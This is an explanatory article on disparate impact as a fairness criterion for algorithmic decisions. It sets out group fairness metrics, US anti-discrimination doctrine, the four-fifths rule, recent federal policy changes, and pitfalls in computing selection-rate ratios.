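# Disparate impact as a fairness criterion for algorithms: equal selection rates across groups and their conflict with other criteria

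## How group fairness is measured

In machine learning, disparate impact measures how unevenly a decision system distributes a favourable decision, such as a job interview or a loan, across groups of people. It is calculated by dividing one group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, by the selection rate of a reference group. A ratio of 1 means that the rates are equal. The name comes from a doctrine of US discrimination law under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Under the doctrine, an employer can try to justify those effects, but the ratio does not take justification into account.

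A sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, defines the groups. Equal selection rates across those groups are only one statistical definition of fairness. According to *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018), researchers had proposed more than twenty. Four of them matter most for disparate impact. They often conflict, although all four are calculated from the same few counts.

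### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a rule that uses what a decision-maker knows about a person to predict something the decision-maker does not know, such as whether an applicant would do a job well. In most classifiers, a model first reduces the application to a single number, called the score, which is higher for applicants more likely to do the job well. The classifier then answers yes if the score is above a threshold and no if it is below.

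Verma and Rubin trained a statistical model on the German Credit Dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. For one applicant, a 22-year-old married woman they call Alice, the model put the probability of good credit at 88%, high enough to count as a prediction of "good". Hiring tools work in much the same way. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) describes products that score people from CVs, questionnaires, recorded video interviews and computer games. Some of these tools rank candidates instead of sorting them into yes and no, and a cutoff position in the ranking then serves as the threshold.

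The threshold is chosen separately from the model. Lowering it lets in more people who would do well and more who would not. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that if wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the rule with the fewest errors accepts everyone whose probability of a good outcome exceeds one half. If wrongly accepting someone is worse, the threshold should be higher. The same model can show no gap between two groups at one threshold and a gap at another, so a fairness figure describes a model and a threshold together.

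### Four counts and five rates

For example, an employer might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, compared with 300 in group B. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group. Every applicant falls into one of four cells: qualified and selected, qualified and rejected, unqualified and selected, or unqualified and rejected.

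| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives, FP) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means the favourable answer, so a false positive is an unqualified person who is selected. Much of the literature uses "positive" for the unfavourable answer, and *Classification* warns that this is a frequent source of confusion. For example, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. A positive there is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the person who receives it, whereas in the hiring example it benefits them.

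Five rates follow from the four counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% |

The base rate is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, so it does not depend on the employer's tool. The selection rate is the share the tool selects, whether or not those applicants are qualified.

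The true positive rate is easy to confuse with the last rate in the table, called positive predictive value or precision, because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selected, while positive predictive value is the share of selected people who were qualified. In group A the two happen to be equal, since the group has 500 qualified applicants and 500 selected ones. In group B the tool selected 240 of the 300 qualified people, or 80%, but those 240 were 63% of the 380 people it selected.

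### The four criteria

A group fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be the same in every group. In symbols, G is a person's group, Y is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the tool selects the person and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the tool selects a member of group A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

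P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

A disparate impact ratio of exactly 1 satisfies this criterion, which some authors call "disparate impact". *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines statistical parity as the people who receive a decision having the same demographic make-up as the whole population. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that this definition is equivalent to equal selection rates, and notes that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses the make-up definition in its framework for assessing discrimination. In the example, group B makes up half of the applicants but 43% of the people selected (380 of 880).

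Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds. This criterion allows selection rates to differ between groups, but only because of differences in qualification. Among equally qualified people, knowing someone's group does not help predict the decision.

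Equal opportunity, from the same paper, keeps the first half of equalized odds and drops the second:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In lending, the criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It places no condition on people who would default.

Predictive parity requires that selected people be equally likely to be qualified in each group:

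P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Chouldechova defines predictive parity for a score at a given threshold. When it holds, people who get a "yes" from the tool are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to.

*Classification* sorts most of the proposed criteria into three families. Demographic parity belongs to "independence" and equalized odds to "separation". Predictive parity is one part of "sufficiency". For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency also requires that rejected people in each group be equally likely to be unqualified.

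The screening tool in the example meets equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but fails demographic parity (50% against 38%) and predictive parity (80% against 63%). Real data can also give mixed results. Verma and Rubin compared men and women who were married or divorced in the German data. Their model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. Among people whose credit was good, it predicted good credit for 86% of both sexes, so it passed equal opportunity. Among people whose credit was bad, it predicted good credit for 70% of the men and 55% of the women, so it failed equalized odds. It passed predictive parity, at 73% for men and 74% for women.

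That last pass was a judgement call, because 73 and 74 are not equal. Verma and Rubin treated gaps of one and three percentage points as minor and a gap of six as a failure, without setting a tolerance beforehand. Exact equality almost never occurs in data, so anyone who applies these criteria has to decide how large a gap to accept.

All four criteria use only the group, the decision and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore which facts about a person went into the score and how the model combined them. In the example, the eight counts in the first table are enough to check all four criteria. An outside auditor can therefore check a tool without seeing its code. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even though the outcome depends on group membership in different ways. Oblivious criteria cannot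 distinguish these situations, which may call for different judgements about fairness.

The criteria are also averages over groups, so they don't guarantee fair treatment for any one person. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. They built examples in which a system satisfies statistical parity but is still blatantly unfair to individuals.

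### Which criteria need a record of who was qualified

An employer can measure demographic parity on the day the tool makes its decisions, because computing both selection rates requires only each applicant's group and result. Bargh and colleagues give this as a reason why legal and professional frameworks so often adopt demographic parity. The other three criteria also require Y, whether each applicant was truly qualified.

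These criteria require different data. Predictive parity concerns only the people selected, whose performance an employer can observe. In practice, a screening tool usually leads to an interview rather than a job, so the employer sees the performance of only those it later hires. Equal opportunity also requires knowing how many of the rejected applicants in each group were qualified. Equalized odds requires no further data, because the employer already knows how many people the tool rejected in each group and can subtract the qualified ones to find how many were unqualified.

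But that number is usually missing. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that computing true positive rates from the accepted people alone always yields an equal opportunity gap of zero. In the example, the people the tool selected include 400 qualified people from group A and 240 from group B. Because all of them were selected, both true positive rates come out at 100%, as they would for any tool, however biased.

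A better approach is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but its errors can distort the fairness measurement. Suppose the model is correct for group A but predicts that 120 of the 620 rejected applicants in group B were qualified, when only 60 were. The estimated true positive rate for group B becomes 240 out of 360, or 67%, instead of 80%, and the employer sees a 13-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction can hide a real gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the distortion depends on how many people in each group the system rejects and on how wrong the second model is about them. Their own algorithm encourages exploration, which means accepting some people it would otherwise reject, because outcomes are observed only for people who are accepted.

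Even complete data may record the wrong outcome. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 20 datasets from research on fair hiring and found little agreement on which outcome to use. One dataset records whether a candidate got a callback, another whether the candidate received an offer, and a third how long employees stayed and how their performance was rated. In one widely used set of 10,000 YouTube clips, paid online workers judged whether the speaker deserved a job interview. Fabris and colleagues urge caution about calling such variables ground truth, especially when a fairness measure depends on them.

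Suppose the 300 "qualified" applicants in group B are those whom past recruiters rated well, and the recruiters overlooked another 100 who could have done the job. The tool treats those 100 like other applicants labeled "unqualified" and selects 20 of them. The recorded true positive rate is still 80% in both groups, and the tool still passes equalized odds, but the real rate in group B is 260 out of 400, or 65%. The selection rates of 50% and 38% do not change, because they do not depend on the recruiters' ratings.

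One weakness of selection rates is that they depend on who counts as an applicant. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the question of whether an auditor should assess a hiring system on the people who applied to that company or on everyone who applied for similar jobs. The choice can change the result. For example, a company with a history of discrimination may have driven away most applicants from one group, yet select the few who still apply at the same rate as other applicants.

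## The legal doctrine behind the term

The US Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Black employees of Duke Power had sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. Title VII forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employees argued that it also forbids some rules that apply equally to everyone.

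### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, Duke Power openly kept Black employees in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. According to the Court's opinion on FindLaw, the company had required a high school diploma for new hires outside that department since 1955. When it stopped confining Black employees to the Labor Department in 1965, it began to require a diploma for transfers out of it. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new employees. It soon let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed both a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass mark was close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

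These rules excluded Black people at a much higher rate than white people. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests. Both ratios come from data outside Duke Power, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black, so they don't measure the company's own selection rates.

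The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but ruled against the company without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". If a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer has to show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did, and employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were doing well in the same departments.

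The Court did not require Duke Power to promote Black and white employees at equal rates. Burger wrote that Congress had not commanded employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins, and that job-related tests remained lawful. An employer can therefore use a valid test even if it produces very unequal selection rates and so fails demographic parity.

### The three stages of a claim

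Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The stages of a claim appear in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the way agencies have applied the doctrine:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
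2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

A disparate impact ratio is relevant only to the plaintiff's initial case. A hiring practice with a ratio of 0.5 is lawful if the employer proves business necessity and the plaintiff cannot identify a less discriminatory alternative.

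The plaintiff's statistics have to concern a specific practice. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court extended the doctrine from tests and diplomas to subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's choice of whom to promote. Four justices added that plaintiffs must identify the practice responsible for the gap, and a majority adopted that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At the Alaskan salmon cannery in that case, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other workers were white, but the Court held that this contrast was not enough. It reasoned that if employers could be taken to court over a racial imbalance alone, many would have no practical option but racial quotas.

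The 1991 Act kept the requirement but lets the plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of facts about an applicant into one score, because the gap may not come from any single fact.

Plaintiffs may also challenge a single step in a longer process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Court held that this result did not excuse the exam, which had kept the individual Black candidates who failed it from promotion. An employer therefore cannot defend a screening tool just by showing that its final hires are balanced.

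The Court and Congress disagreed mainly about the employer's defence. Under *Wards Cove*, the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The 1991 Act put the burden of persuasion back on the employer. But Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the current dispute is about how strict a standard those terms set.

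The law is also unsettled on how good an alternative practice has to be. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes the statute, it inserts the words "an equally effective" in brackets, a standard it takes from *Watson* and *Wards Cove*, and it counts cost as part of effectiveness. But the 1991 Act refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. Under a strict "equally effective" test, an employer could refuse a plaintiff's alternative hiring model that halves the gap in selection rates but is slightly less accurate than the employer's own.

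### Intent under the Constitution

The Constitution gives less protection against neutral rules than Title VII does. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test that they failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection simply because it affects a greater proportion of one race. Challengers have to prove a discriminatory purpose. Unequal results can be evidence of that purpose, but they are usually not enough alone. Under Title VII, the unequal result is part of the violation, and the plaintiff does not have to prove what the employer intended.

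Even in a case about intent, challengers must show that a policy harmed them, and courts disagree about how to measure the harm. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions rules for selective public school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. The challengers say the county chose neutral rules to admit fewer Asian American students. The deciding issue is whether comparison with the applicant pool is the right measure of harm.

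Whether new rules appear to harm a group can depend on the comparison used. Suppose a group makes up 40% of a school's applicants, and its share of places falls from 70% under the old rules to 45% under the new ones. Its selection rate is still 1.23 times that of everyone else, but it has lost more than a third of its places. A court that looked only at the applicant pool would find no harm, even if officials had adopted the new rules to cause that loss.

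The Court declined a similar case from Fairfax County, Virginia, in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito. Its ruling in the Montgomery County case will concern the Constitution rather than Title VII. But selection rates are also based on comparing the people selected with the pool of applicants, so a ruling against that comparison might give lawyers an argument in employment cases.

### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

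*Griggs* did not establish how large a gap has to be before an employer must justify it. In October 1972, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission became the first official body to publish a figure, 80%, which a panel of 32 professionals had proposed. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the same figure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an "adverse impact" counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by collecting evidence that it is related to the job.

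Under the four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not treat a rate above four-fifths that way (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The screening tool described earlier selected 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. To reach the threshold of 0.8, it would have had to select 40% of group B.

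The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying, as a history of discrimination might. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual. For example, an employer that campaigns for more women to apply may attract many with little relevant experience, which may lower the selection rate for women.

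An employer can validate a procedure in three ways. Criterion-related validity requires data showing that the procedure predicts, or correlates with, important elements of work behaviour. Content validity means the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the procedure measures a trait important for success in the job.

Criterion-related evidence is the type closest to what machine-learning developers already do when they compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. Both are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes.

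### Why courts prefer significance tests

The four-fifths rule does not adjust for the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from group A and three of ten from group B, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.8. One more offer to group B would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Even if the employer had chosen eight of the twenty applicants at random, group B would have received three or fewer places about a third of the time.

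Large applicant pools create the opposite problem. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 4,200 of 10,000 from group B, the ratio of selection rates is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule even though chance would almost never produce a gap that large in a pool of that size.

A significance test takes the number of applicants into account. A common version divides the gap in selection rates by the amount that the gap would typically vary by chance:

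z = (s_A − s_B) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, s is the rate for both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. In the large example, z is about 11, so the gap is about 11 standard deviations from zero. Courts often look for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations, a convention from Supreme Court cases of 1977. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap of more than two standard deviations would appear about 5% of the time.

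Judges have preferred evidence of statistical significance because it addresses the question they have to answer at the start of a claim, which is whether the practice or chance produced the gap. In *Watson*, four justices observed that the four-fifths rule had been only a rule of thumb for courts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a hair test for drugs. The ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99, but a federal appeals court held that the plaintiffs had shown a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant over several years of testing.

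Significance tests also have a serious weakness for automated tools, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap is statistically significant. If a tool scores a million people from each group and selects 50.0% of one and 49.8% of the other, the gap is almost three standard deviations. Under the Guidelines, practical significance therefore matters too. An auditor needs both the ratio of selection rates, to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, and a significance test, to judge whether it might be due to chance.

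### What federal agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims before the Justice Department issued its opinion in June 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

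In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money, such as schools and hospitals. In 2026, the Transportation, Education and Health departments and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew disparate impact provisions.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion of 9 June 2026, requested by EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The agencies that had adopted the Guidelines then began to abandon them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department rescinded its copy, which applied to federal contractors, effective 26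 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive provisions, including the validation framework. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule to be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review. The review was still under way in October, and the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

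The records proposal may matter more for measurement than the loss of the four-fifths rule. Without the rule, anyone can still compare selection rates, but only if the employer has recorded who applied and which group they belonged to. The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the agency argued the data are unnecessary for enforcement and might even promote discrimination. The reports describe people already employed, so they cannot show selection rates, but investigators can use them to identify employers whose hiring deserves a closer look.

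On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how Title VII applies when employers use arrest and conviction records in hiring. The decision took effect immediately.

### What remains in statute

These agencies cannot repeal a law passed by Congress, so the effect of a withdrawal depends on whether disparate impact liability comes from such a law or from the agency's own regulations, and on who can sue.

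| Law | Source of disparate impact liability | Private suits for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | *Griggs*, then the Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Supreme Court's reading of the statute, 2005 | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court's reading of the statute, 2015 | Yes |
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | Agency regulations | No, since a Supreme Court decision of 2001 |

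The withdrawals have the greatest effect under Title VI. Only the government could enforce the statute's disparate impact regulations, so once an agency rescinds them, nobody can bring a claim under them.

In employment, workers and applicants can still sue, and the three stages of a claim remain the same. But they lose the EEOC as an investigator and as a party that could bring large cases itself. According to the National Law Review article, the Guidelines gave employers an accepted method of proving business necessity. After the rescission, employers would still have to prove it, but without an official method. Courts may continue to use the Guidelines' principles as persuasive evidence of good practice. States can also enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter than federal law.

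### The argument over the 2026 opinion

The administration's central objection is that disparate impact liability pushes employers towards the racial discrimination that the law forbids. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Office reasons that because the government may not order employers to discriminate by race, it may not pressure them to do so either.

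The Office would keep the doctrine only as a way to uncover hidden intent. In its view, employers need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. The Office relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It also objects to the burden of validation, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

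Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They note that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They say that the Office cites no evidence that the doctrine pressures employers into race-based decisions, and that it relies on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also argue that *Callais* is different because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring, and warn that the Office's standard would let employers use AI tools without testing them against the requirements of the job.

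The critics have the stronger case on the meaning of Title VII. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school graduation, the same kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it. Twenty years later, Congress required employers to "demonstrate" business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in their favour.

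The constitutional question is more open, because in *Ricci* the Court expressly declined to decide whether fear of disparate impact liability can ever justify race-conscious action under the Constitution. When it accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. A court could share that concern without accepting the Office's weak version of business necessity, because Title VII already requires more than a disparity for liability.

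The opinion does not bind judges and cannot protect employers from private or state lawsuits, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes. Parties to those lawsuits can still raise its arguments in court. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that future legal challenges to the doctrine will use them.

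## The disparate impact ratio and how it is computed

Machine-learning researchers turned the four-fifths rule into a formula. The standard version comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. Under their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(D = 1 | G = minority) / P(D = 1 | G = majority) ≤ 0.8

The top of the fraction is the minority group's selection rate and the bottom is the majority group's.

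Demographic parity holds when the ratio equals 1, so the threshold of 0.8 sets how far below parity the minority group's rate may fall. The screening tool described earlier has a ratio of 0.76, so it fails both tests. If it had selected 45% of group B instead of 38%, the ratio would have been 0.9, which passes the threshold but falls short of demographic parity.

The same formula works on recorded outcomes as well as on decisions. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, has a function that returns the ratio of selection rates if the user supplies a model's predictions and the ratio of base rates if the user supplies only the true outcomes. In the screening example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.76 and the ratio of base rates is 0.60 (30% divided by 50%). A reported "disparate impact" of 0.60 could therefore describe the applicants' recorded qualifications rather than any tool's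 decisions.

### Ratio or difference

An auditor can also subtract one selection rate from the other. The difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1, but using the difference instead of the ratio can change which of two systems with unequal rates ranks as worse.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two hiring processes. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75 and a difference of half a percentage point. The other hires 90% and 73%, for a ratio of 0.81 and a difference of 17 points. Only the first ratio is below four-fifths. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap amounts to 5 jobs in the first process and 170 in the second. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

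Unlike the difference, the ratio measures the proportion of opportunities a group loses. A Black applicant who applies to many employers like the first one can expect a quarter fewer offers than a white applicant. For very selective jobs, any difference in percentage points is small, so the ratio is more informative to an auditor.

### Which outcome to count

Suppose a bank approves 99% of applicants from one group and 95% from another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.96, close to parity. But the bank rejects 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the rejection rates differ fivefold. The difference between the groups is 4 percentage points for both approvals and rejections.

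When almost everyone gets the favourable outcome, the ratio of selection rates is unlikely to fall below four-fifths. For that to happen, the bank would have to reject more than 20% of the second group, over twenty times the first group's rejection rate. Almost everyone also passed the Boston police hair test, which had a ratio of 0.99.

A worse error can occur when the outcome a program counts as "positive" harms the person who receives it. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, applied their auditing software to the COMPAS risk scores of criminal defendants. The software counted a medium or high risk score as positive and divided the rate of such scores for Black defendants by the rate for everyone else. The ratio was 1.81, above the 0.8 threshold, so COMPAS passed even though Black defendants had received the harmful label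 almost twice as often as everyone else.

The difference in the same rates was 26 points, which exceeded the software's limit of 20. Together, the two figures imply that about 58% of Black defendants and 32% of the others were labeled medium or high risk. About 42% and 68% therefore received low scores, and the ratio of those rates is 0.62, which clearly fails the ratio test. Yuan and Wang noticed the problem and left the ratio out of the rest of their analysis.

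### Which groups to compare

Feldman and colleagues divide by the majority group's selection rate, while the four-fifths rule divides by the highest rate, whichever group has it. Oracle compares each group with everyone outside it in its AutoMLx software. The choice can decide whether an employer passes, as in this example with three groups:

| | Applicants | Selection rate | Ratio to majority group | Ratio to highest rate | Ratio to everyone else |
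|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Group 2 | 300 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Group 3 | 200 | 56% | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

Group 2 falls below four-fifths only in comparison with group 3. Dividing by the majority's rate also misses any disadvantage to the majority. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the ratio is 2, so a test for values below 0.8 does not detect the disparity.

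Using the highest rate as the standard also has a drawback, because a very small group can have the highest rate by chance. If group 3 had only five applicants and the employer selected four of them, the highest rate would be 80%, and group 1's ratio would fall to 0.63.

With several groups, a common summary is the lowest selection rate divided by the highest, which is 0.75 in the table. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, computes the ratio this way. This ratio tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if every applicant has the same chance of selection. If that chance is 30% and each group has 100 applicants, the lowest rate will be less than 80% of the highest about 30% of the time with two groups and about 90% of the time with six. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns of this problem and recommends statistical corrections.

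Auditors have a good reason to examine groups defined by race and sex together, because comparing one attribute at a time can hide a gap. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a job. The employer selects 60% of white men and of Black women, but 40% of white women and of Black men. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are both 1. Across the four combined groups, the lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.67.

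Splitting the data by an attribute that is not sensitive, such as department, can reverse the result. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of the men who applied for graduate study than of the women. Yet only 4 of its 85 departments showed bias against women, and 6 showed bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Departmental rates are better for judging whether a department chose unfairly, but they do not show whether the university gave too few places to the departments that women preferred.

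### Where the cutoff falls

Raghavan and Kim point out that the ratio also depends on the score at which an employer draws the line. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. The employer could put the cutoff in any of these places:

| Cutoff | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Difference |
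|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below A's average | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 15 points |
| At A's average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 19 points |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 9 points |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 1.7 points |

The scores are the same in every row. As the employer becomes more selective, the ratio keeps falling, while the difference grows and then shrinks.

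An employer could exploit this by setting a low cutoff for the first screen, where the ratio is 0.82, and then using the same scores to rank the people who got through. The screen would pass the four-fifths rule even though the final choices heavily favoured group A. Other employers use no cutoff and interview applicants in order of score until they make an offer, so a ratio calculated at an assumed cutoff does not describe how they select. Raghavan and Kim also consider selection-rate tests ill-suited to AI systems that write free text about candidates, because that output is not a yes-or-no decision.

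### How many people the data cover

Like the four-fifths rule, the formula ignores the number of applicants, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition leaves out statistical significance. If an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.75 falls below the 0.8 threshold, although the gap is less than half a standard deviation. If the employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.96 passes, although the gap is about 2.8 standard deviations.

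A confidence interval shows the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it together. Statisticians usually calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of approximately

SE = √[(1 − s_A)/(n_A s_A) + (1 − s_B)/(n_B s_B)]

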